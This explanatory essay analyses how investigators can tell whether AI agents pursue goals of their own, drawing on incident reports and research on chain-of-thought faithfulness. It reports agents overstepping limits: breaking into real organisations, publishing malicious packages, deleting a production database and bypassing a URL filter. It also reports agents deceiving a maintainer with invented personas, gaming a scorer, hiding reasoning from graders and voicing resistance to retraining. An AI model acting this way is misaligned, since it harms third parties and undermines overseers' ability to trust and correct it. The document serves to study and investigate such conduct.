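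Hiding conduct from the launcher is harder to interpret. It suggests that the agent's behaviour takes account of what she would object to, which makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely. But people hide shortcuts at work just to get the work accepted, and a model trained on graded tasks could learn the same habit. Resistance to correction is also ambiguous, since three of the models in the shutdown experiments stopped resisting once the prompt specified which instruction took priority.

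An aim that recurs under unrelated prompts comes closest to the definition of an emergent goal, but investigators have to check that the end recurs and not only the means. A model that searches for other people's passwords whenever it gets stuck has a habit that it brings to any job the launcher sets. It would be stronger evidence of an emergent goal if a model used unrelated jobs, such as fixing a website, translating a letter and planning a holiday, to copy itself to new servers.

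### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list of cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. The list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contained 44 cases by June 2026. It grew out of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

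METR used an AI agent to search public documents, which found 24 of the cases in its catalogue, 21 in Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about its models) and 3 in an OpenAI blog post. Another 18 come from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR picked these 18 as the most interesting after a quick review of its cheating cases, which included more than 100 solutions. Companies in the assessment supplied the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the catalogue largely avoids the objection that Summerfield and colleagues raised against the blackmail experiments.

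METR (2026) scores each incident for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a test runs. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users or erasing evidence.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers run from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting an active human investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. An incident ranks higher for overreach if a person would have found the agent's feat more difficult, and higher for deception if investigators would have had more trouble uncovering it reliably.

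Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7, which is also the grader, and at least 14 more involve other Claude models. Its rankings of these incidents might therefore be lenient. Any leniency should only change an incident's position within its tier, though, so it probably doesn't affect the main counts.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

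The catalogue is good evidence that agents sometimes knowingly act against their users and cover it up. Like news coverage of strange runs, it can't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show which company's agents are worst. Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic's system cards, but that may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. METR warns that companies may have missed or not disclosed much more severe incidents.

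The catalogue provides little evidence about goals, since its two scales match the first two rows of the table. An agent that cheats on a programming test and then lies about it can score on both scales, even though it was told to pass the test. A third scale, for whether the act could have served the assigned task, would make the catalogue more useful to anyone looking for emergent goals.

### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

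The well-known case of ROME would score high on that third scale. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an agent that teams affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained to carry out long tasks with software tools. During training, the agent opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside machine and used processors meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency.

The researchers first took the activity for an ordinary security breach and only later traced it to the model, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). TechRound, citing Forbes, adds that Alibaba's firewall had flagged unusual outgoing traffic, which repeatedly coincided with particular training episodes.

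The researchers wrote that these events "were not triggered by prompts requesting tunneling or mining" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). They also wrote that the behaviour went "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox" (quoted in Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, 2026). But developers can intend a boundary without stating it to the agent. Neither quotation shows that ROME had instructions to stay inside the sandbox, so the case can't be counted as breaking a stated limit.

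The mining looks like gathering resources the task cannot use. The researchers call the mining and the hidden connection "instrumental side effects" of letting a model use tools while reinforcement learning optimises its behaviour. An instrumental act is a means to an end, but that phrase doesn't identify the end. TechRound says extra computing power and network access improved ROME's reward score. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' complaint that mining took computing power away from training.

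At least two other explanations don't assume the agent had a goal in mining. The first is that reinforcement learning makes a model try many actions, most of them useless, and a model trained on text about people misusing cloud machines might try misusing them too. The second is that the agent may have installed outside software that contained a hidden mining program. Tracing the activity to the model counts against the second explanation, but less so if the trace only showed that the agent had started the program.

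It would also help to know where the coins went, whether the agent ever tried to keep or spend them, and what it was supposed to be doing in the episodes that coincided with the traffic. If it started mining during many unrelated tasks, the case for a trained tendency or an emergent goal would be much stronger. If it mined in only a few episodes out of a very large number, the mining could be the sort of oddity that a large training run is bound to produce.

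The paper attracted little attention for two months, until a researcher posted a screenshot of its safety section that drew about 1.7 million views. ROME is better evidence than the matplotlib agent that a model can do something its instructions don't account for, but it isn't yet good evidence that the model wanted money.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to solve a challenge in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, in which agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations.

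In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to press one maintainer for approval. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

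AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not forbidden them to use the open internet against outsiders or to deceive people. AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. It had also misconfigured some prompts, so the agent wrongly believed it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope.

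The instructions explain much of the agent's behavior in runs with a faulty prompt, because an agent that has to solve a challenge and sees no permitted solution can only give up or overreach. But AISI says the agent behaved the same way in other runs, where it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. How much the faulty prompts explain therefore depends on how many of the ten runs had one.

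The agent deceived the maintainer, whose approval it needed, and not AISI, so the deception doesn't fit the second row of the table despite the resemblance. The false identities were useful for the task, at least as the agent had come to pursue it. Persisting after the maintainer objected wasn't resistance to the launcher's correction, since AISI had not yet noticed anything. AISI itself concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. That makes it a serious case of overreach, since an agent able to plan the deception had every reason to know that nobody had authorised it.

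Similar conduct appeared in several runs, but the runs all involved the same kind of challenge and were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. When text passes from one run to the next, an aim can recur without each model arriving at it separately. Agents also helped their peers in the Hugging Face intrusion of the same month.

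The differences between models are more informative. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models never did in a combined 44 runs. The shared messages make these percentages less reliable, and some models may have lacked the skill to overstep. Still, the gap between two such capable models would be surprising if the instructions were the whole explanation.

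Experts interviewed in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* drew different lessons. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," said Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who sees old-fashioned reward hacking in a setting that humans had made permissive. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, stressed that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when those look useful, even though preventing this is worth billions of dollars to the developers.

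Mitchell's account fits the faulty prompts well, but it does not easily explain the runs in which an intended solution was available. Hobbhahn's fits a tendency that several companies' training methods produce. Either account could be true even if the agents had no agenda of their own.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Two days after AISI discovered its incident, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each model had been doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

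The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where Claude could look for the information. Claude could in fact reach the internet, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The sentence about internet access was a false description and didn't forbid anything. An agent that reached a real website therefore broke no stated limit and had some reason to think the site was part of the exercise.

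Anthropic at first said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal. In a longer assessment in September, it withdrew part of this diagnosis, which had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning about whether the systems were real. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. It still found that no model had pursued anything beyond its assigned task.

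Out of context, some of the conduct seems to belong in the lower half of the table. Mythos 5 went looking for cryptocurrency, as ROME had. According to Mythos 5's log, it needed to pay for a phone number so that it could open an email account and use that to publish a malicious software package, which it expected its fictional target to install. Fifteen real systems eventually installed the package. The plan was reckless, but each step served the exercise. Nobody has published a similar explanation linking ROME's mining to its task.

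Two other models carried on after their tasks had become impossible. One, an internal research model, lost its target because the test shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched for the target elsewhere, concluded that the internet it had found was a replica, and broke into an outside company's system. Anthropic later reran the model with one added instruction, which gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty. When the reruns started from the point where the model discovered that the target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. It gave up within ten turns in only 40 per cent of the reruns that started later, when it was already reasoning about whether its surroundings were real.

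The model in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the command, and tried seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into a third party's machine. An agent with its own reasons to continue would be unlikely to ask to stop eight times. If the log had not included the failed requests, the run could easily be mistaken for that of an agent that had adopted a new goal after its task was over.

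Anthropic also used reruns to test whether its models would respect limits that the original prompts had left out. For Opus 4.7, it went back to the period when the model was attacking a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. For Mythos 5, it chose points just before harmful acts.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Reruns in which the model held back |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 31% |
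| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was a real, long-established business | 33% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 77% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope, three turns earlier | 40% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, immediately beforehand | 90% |

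Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. It had assumed that the attack was authorised, and it stopped when the operator said otherwise. We would expect this from an agent that overreaches because its instructions do not rule it out. An agent with an aim of its own should have been harder to stop, unless it was waiting for a better opportunity.

The Mythos 5 results further weaken the inference in the first row of the table. The model usually obeyed a limit it had just read, but its own continued activity could lead it to break the limit within three turns. The original run lasted more than 1,800 actions, long enough that an agent could break a rule from its first prompt without having a competing motive. The reruns may exaggerate the effect, because they began in the middle of an attack and the model may have been continuing a pattern already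 in its context.

In July, Anthropic praised its internal research model for stopping when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic later reran the model from that moment, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. A single act, whether restrained or alarming, is therefore a poor guide to a model's dispositions.

Some models also behaved this way under prompts that had nothing to do with hacking. In simulated tests, Anthropic gave models tasks in areas such as general programming and data engineering that they couldn't complete without probing or crossing the boundary of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross in 59 per cent of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. The models that tried used the same means on different tasks, always to complete the task they had at the time, which is the pattern of a trained tendency.

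Evidence from training supports this reading. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on some impossible tasks, where it was rewarded for accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic chose the second because its employees found it more usable, but now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake.

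In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training a partly trained Mythos 5 on a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10 (most biased reasoning), compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic hasn't found a single root cause, but it suspects reward hacking is the main reason some models cross sandbox boundaries more than others.

The conclusion that no model had a goal beyond its task is still Anthropic's judgement of its own products. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR will need those transcripts to look for an aim that persists under unrelated prompts, which would be hard to detect from four hacking exercises from the same testing partner.

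## What the agent's reasoning and internal states can show

The transcripts METR will read include the chain of thought that agents of this kind write out as they work, along with their commands and the results. The developer can also inspect the numbers the model computes while writing that chain of thought. An investigator can learn a good deal about motive from both, but has to know how often they mislead.

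### What reasoning adds to a record of actions

An agent's reasoning can show whether it noticed a limit, which goal it was pursuing, whether it thought it was in a test, and whether it treated someone's message as an order. If the booking agent wrote "the help page tells me to start three servers, so I'll do that", the engineer would have good reason to suspect a prompt injection.

Suppose the booking site slows down on Saturday night. A note on the server tells the agent to ask before spending more than £20, and the agent rents a £90 server without asking. Two invented pieces of reasoning could come just before the rental. One shows a misunderstanding:

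> The site is slow. The notes cap spending at £20 without approval. The hosting page lists this as an "approved plan", so she must have cleared it already. I'm renting it.

The other shows a knowing breach:

> The site is slow. The notes cap spending at £20 without approval. I don't have approval, and she won't answer before Monday. I'm renting it anyway and filing it under maintenance so nobody queries it.

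The two agents' action logs could be identical up to the rental. The hosting company used "approved" to mean only that the plan works with the site's software, so the agent that misread the label simply made a mistake, and a clearer note might have prevented it. A clearer note would do little to stop the agent that understood the limit and overreached, so the engineer would have to put a limit on the card itself. Neither excerpt is evidence of an emergent goal, since both agents were trying to speed up the site.

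All of this assumes the agent acted for the reasons it wrote down. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

### How often models disclose what influenced them

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known measurements of how often models' reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their experiments and extends them to other models. Chen's team added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favoured one of the answers. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not evidence of faithfulness.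 When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Models not trained for reasoning may be even less likely to report what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 described a hint's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

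Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights, several of them released between late 2025 and early 2026. A hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. Rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not strongly related to model size. R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly double its rate in Anthropic's experiments. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to R1, and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement. A second method of grading the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. Because the rate depends so much on how it is measured, an investigator can't take a model's published faithfulness rate and apply it to an incident.

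The type of hint mattered as well.

| What the hint told the model | Cases in which its reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

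The models were more open about using illicit information than about giving in to social pressure. If agents follow the same pattern, their reasoning is more likely to reveal that they used a stolen password than that they were sticking to a position from an earlier session. That would make investigations harder, because an agent with a memory file is always reading about its earlier positions.

Investigators need the agent's reasoning as well as its final report. With a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission. They may simply have left it out because the question asked only for an answer. Either way, a launcher who reads only the agent's messages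 will miss most of these admissions.

A model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful even when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary benchmark questions and found that reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. One warning sign is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time.

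### How much silence is worth

Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that a certain text influenced an agent, and the agent never mentions the text in its reasoning. If agents disclose such influences 25 per cent of the time and never claim an influence that wasn't there, the likelihood ratio for silence is 0.75, which lowers her estimate only from 50 to 43 per cent. Her estimate would fall to 9 per cent at the 89.9 per cent disclosure rate of the best model in Young's test, but would barely change at the 2 per cent rate from the reward experiment.

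These figures probably overstate how much investigators can infer when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a motive. A model can quote a hint from its prompt, but it may be less able to report a tendency that came from training, because there is no text to quote.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which reasoning can fail to match the computation behind an answer. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may benefit from the extra computing steps that writing gives it, although the words don't describe those steps. Or it may encode information in its choice of words (steganography). Planted hints mainly detect justifications written after the fact. To test whether the words matter, researchers delete or alter parts of the reasoning and check whether the answer gets worse. To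 look for steganography, they reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If a developer penalises certain thoughts in the chain of thought during training, the model may also stop writing them down and go on behaving as before.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind has also called its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, more challenging to monitor than earlier ones, though it still considers the model's reasoning legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. Reasoning can also be hard to read. OpenAI recently published some agents' reasoning alongside "plain-language interpretations", and an investigator who uses such interpretations has to trust whoever wrote them.

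### Reasoning that suits the act

The same model, reading the same files, produces both an agent's reasoning and its actions. If the persona file contains "Don't stand down", the agent may write that it refuses to back down whether or not the line affected what it did, because playing a defiant character includes thinking like one. Removing the line and rerunning the agent is a better test than counting how often its reasoning repeats the line. The reruns of the blackmail scenario are a similar reason for caution, since removing the models' talk of survival barely changed how often they chose blackmail.

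An agent's reasoning can also include excuses for its actions. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet was a simulation while it was publishing its malicious package, and Anthropic at first accepted this explanation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the results of the original run's actions, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only three of them, about 1 per cent, as signs of the real internet. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not considered whether the rest were real.

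The gap doesn't prove that the model was insincere, because a model that sincerely trusted its prompt would also have read the evidence differently from the copies. The copies hadn't read that prompt, which denied the model internet access, and they were answering a direct question.

Anthropic's edited reruns are more informative because they tested whether the model's stated belief affected its actions. Anthropic returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the network was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88 per cent of runs, far more often than when Anthropic added evidence of a simulation or added nothing. But it still acted outside its sandbox about 45 per cent of the time, a rate similar to that in the other runs.

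Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, in 22 per cent of runs it searched for a simulated way to upload it. The model's belief in a simulation affected its behaviour only in that any remaining doubt that the host was on the public internet was enough for it to go ahead. Anthropic calls this recklessness, and found no sign in the reasoning that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

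Anthropic tried out new monitors that search agents' reasoning for sabotage and severe recklessness. They would have missed this incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An investigator who reads thousands of lines of a confident agent's reasoning could make the same mistake.

### Explanations after the event

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. The deletion took nine seconds and a single API call to the company's cloud provider. The agent then wrote the line that Live Science used as its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

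In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane (posting as lifeof_jer), says the agent wrote its "confession" when asked to account for itself, and listed the specific safety rules it had broken. The confession reads like an admission of a knowing breach. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, instead describes a mistake by an agent that had misinterpreted a routine task.

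The confession can't establish which account is right. A language model writes each reply from the text in its context. When somebody asks why it deleted a database, it processes the conversation again and produces a fitting answer, and an apology fits well when the customer has just lost their data. The answer need not draw on the computation that led to the deletion. An agent that had overlooked the rules at the time could still find them in its instructions afterwards, compare them with the log, and write that it had violated them all.

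Such an explanation may be correct. If the agent had written before the deletion that it was about to break a rule, it could report this accurately later, but the earlier reasoning would be better evidence.

Anthropic's tests on Mythos 5 show how much these answers depend on when and how somebody asks. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers. The rate later fell to almost zero and stayed there while the model published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real kept growing. After the software compressed the long transcript for the second time, the rate rose to about 40 per cent.

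The rate rose from 13 to 27 per cent when researchers described their question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When the model conceded some chance of real harm, they asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the concession in 56 per cent of these cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. Contradictory answers can't all be accurate reports of what the model believed.

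Questions about facts are more promising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes a test in which Claude models could come across leaked answers while working. When asked about the leak afterward, they admitted seeing it in the vast majority of cases. They were less forthcoming in their own summaries, especially when the system prompt described using leaked information as cheating. An investigator with the log can check whether an agent opened a file, so such an admission saves her time even if she doesn't trust it.

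She could also test whether a confession contains anything the log doesn't. If she gives the PocketOS log to a different model, asks it to explain the deletion in the first person and gets much the same confession, she has little reason to think the original drew on inside knowledge.

### Comparing reasoning with internal states

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is representing from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. This doesn't depend on the model's own account, so it can sometimes show where what a model writes differs from what it represents internally. Anthropic's main tool for this, a natural language autoencoder, translates activations into short English descriptions.

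In a test described in Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 needed data from a public website, but its system prompt prohibited direct internet access and the sandbox blocked its first attempt. The model wrote "Let me just try to see if the network is actually reachable", then split the web address into fragments that the filter wouldn't recognise. The decoder described the activations on those fragments as "a deliberate partial-URL hack to bypass the https:// filter".

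The decoding supports a knowing breach over an innocent check of the connection. However, the command was already strong evidence of a knowing breach, since checking a connection doesn't require disguising the address. The decoder might also have picked up what the text was doing without showing that the model intended it. Interpretability adds more when the actions are ambiguous. In another case, Mythos 5 had to search a collection of papers exhaustively but gave up after one query. The decoder's output suggested that the model associated that moment with running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left. If that is correct, the apparent disobedience was partly a mistake.

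Anthropic warns that the decoder can hallucinate. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it is reasoning about that idea or acting on it. In one staged conversation, an investigator asked Mythos 5 whether it would consent to retraining. The model calmly declined and ruled out sabotage, while the decoder produced phrases such as "resist unjust shutdown" and "weighing sabotage to avoid its own dissolution of awareness". The conversation was about the model's autonomy and its objection to retraining, so those ideas could have been active whether or not the model had adopted them, and its behaviour showed no corresponding resistance.

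For the same reason, a feature (an internal pattern that researchers link to a concept) doesn't prove a lasting goal merely because it concerns deception or concealment. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis of an earlier Claude model, reports that features linked to concealment and strategic manipulation were active during some of the model's transgressions. In one training episode, the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from the grader but left this out of its written reasoning. Yet Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview concludes that the model doesn't have the kind of dangerous, coherent goals that would raise the main risks the report examined.

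The features are compatible with that conclusion, since a model may conceal a shortcut only to get its work accepted. To identify an emergent goal, researchers would need to find a representation of the same goal across unrelated tasks, including tasks whose prompts don't suggest it, and show that it influences the model's behavior.

Investigators can test an internal pattern's influence by suppressing it and watching for a change in behaviour, much as they would delete a sentence from a prompt. In a somewhat different version of Mythos 5, Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to the thought that a grader would mark the work. The model became less likely to flag minor choices as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, and declare that it had followed instructions, and its reward scores fell. This is good evidence that an unspoken thought about graders shaped the model's behaviour,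 but the effects were mostly on style, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misconduct.

Only someone with access to a model's weights can examine its activations. The developer has that access, and so does anyone else if the weights are public. Nobody can yet examine the matplotlib agent's activations, because its model is unknown.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes both reruns and the agent's reasoning harder to interpret. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or may do harm because it assumes nothing is real.

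A model that suspects it is being tested often doesn't say so. According to a blog summary by harshitrathod (2026), Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview's internals found that the model privately considered this possibility in about 29 per cent of behavioural tests. Anthropic judged that rate low enough, together with other evidence, to remain confident in the results. In one test of the later Mythos 5, the model stopped partway through a harmful text and declined to continue. It wrote nothing about a test, but the decoder produced "My best guess is you're testing whether I'll comply". Anthropic couldn't determine whether the suspicion had contributed to the refusal.

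Suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested may not reveal how it normally behaves. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this suppression modestly increased that model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave worse when it thinks the situation is real, or that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. In the second case, the model would ask the same question with real users, and the suppression would have removed a safeguard. Finding out which explanation is right should not be very hard, according to thezvi.

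Clean reruns are also less reassuring if the agent suspected a test without saying so. Suppose an investigator has 300 clean reruns, the agent suspected a test in 29 per cent of them, and it always behaves well when suspicious. Only 213 runs are then evidence of how it behaves when unsuspecting, so the upper bound on its rate of harm in that state rises from 1 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. This correction is small, but it would be much larger if suspicion arose mainly when the agent had an opportunity to misbehave, because the investigator would lose the runs that matter most.

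Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated, and this time they were right. This result could come from a model that can tell fake targets from real ones and attacks only the fakes, or from one that would also convince itself that the real internet was simulated. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic would need a simulation that the model believes is real.

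## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also taking a test, but the systems they attacked were real. OpenAI had launched them to measure how well two of its models could hack. The case is unusually well documented. The launcher and the substance of its instructions are known, and outsiders have examined about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning.

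Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's report is a technical account of the incident and the training that preceded it. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organisations work on AI safety.

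### From a message board to a break-in

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox. But the agents all downloaded software from the same internal store, and some of them discovered that they could leave messages for each other there.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent that lacks a file leaves a note in the store asking other agents to upload it |
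| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious traffic to agents in a hacking test, but decide they needn't stop the test |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents brings the store down; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages, and restarts its tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and shares them |
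| 11–13 July | Hundreds of agents break into Hugging Face's live systems, until many stop running at once and Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| 19–21 July | Agents break into OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert; OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack and says so publicly |

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

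### What OpenAI told the agents

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves the break-in worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told the agent to use only the specified vulnerability and said that it would fail if it used any other approach.

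The exact wording of the prompt isn't public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits it and that ExploitGym comes with standard templates that companies can use as they are or adapt. The wording could matter because an agent that reads "you must not use another route" has received a prohibition, while one that reads "you will fail if you use another route" may treat this as a fact about the marking and look for a way around the marker.

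The substance of OpenAI's request is still enough to rule out faithful execution. OpenAI asked for break-ins only into test programs, and no reasonable reading of that covers another company's live servers.

### Trying to pass an impossible test

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be done as instructed, using the specified vulnerability, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability can be exploited. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

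We would expect this pattern if agents went to the board because they were stuck. An agent that wanted allies or computing power for its own sake would have had much the same reason to join even if its task were solvable. Time may explain some of the gap, since OpenAI also found that agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join, and an agent with an impossible task has longer to look around. Even then, the agent would have been looking because of its task.

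The break-in itself is harder to connect to the task. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything, so they could have submitted their flags without attacking Hugging Face. An investigator who knew only this might conclude that the attack did not help with the test, and might suspect that the agents had another goal.

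The transcripts show that the agents had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong route. Many went to Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI never used such a check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. Their mistake about how they would be scored seems to have caused much of the attack.

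Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and tag every reason it found for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
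| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the model tagged about 60 per cent of agents with the scorer and about 30 per cent with solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags closely.

The figure of 97 is less decisive than it looks because most agents had several reasons. Two thirds also wanted infrastructure or credentials, which an agent with larger ambitions would want too. Agents' behavior after Hugging Face stopped looking useful is better evidence. One leading coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its test, but it seemed to lose interest when the agents it sent to look found no connection. An agent that valued access for its own sake should have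 kept going. However, the coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

### Knowing that the target was out of scope

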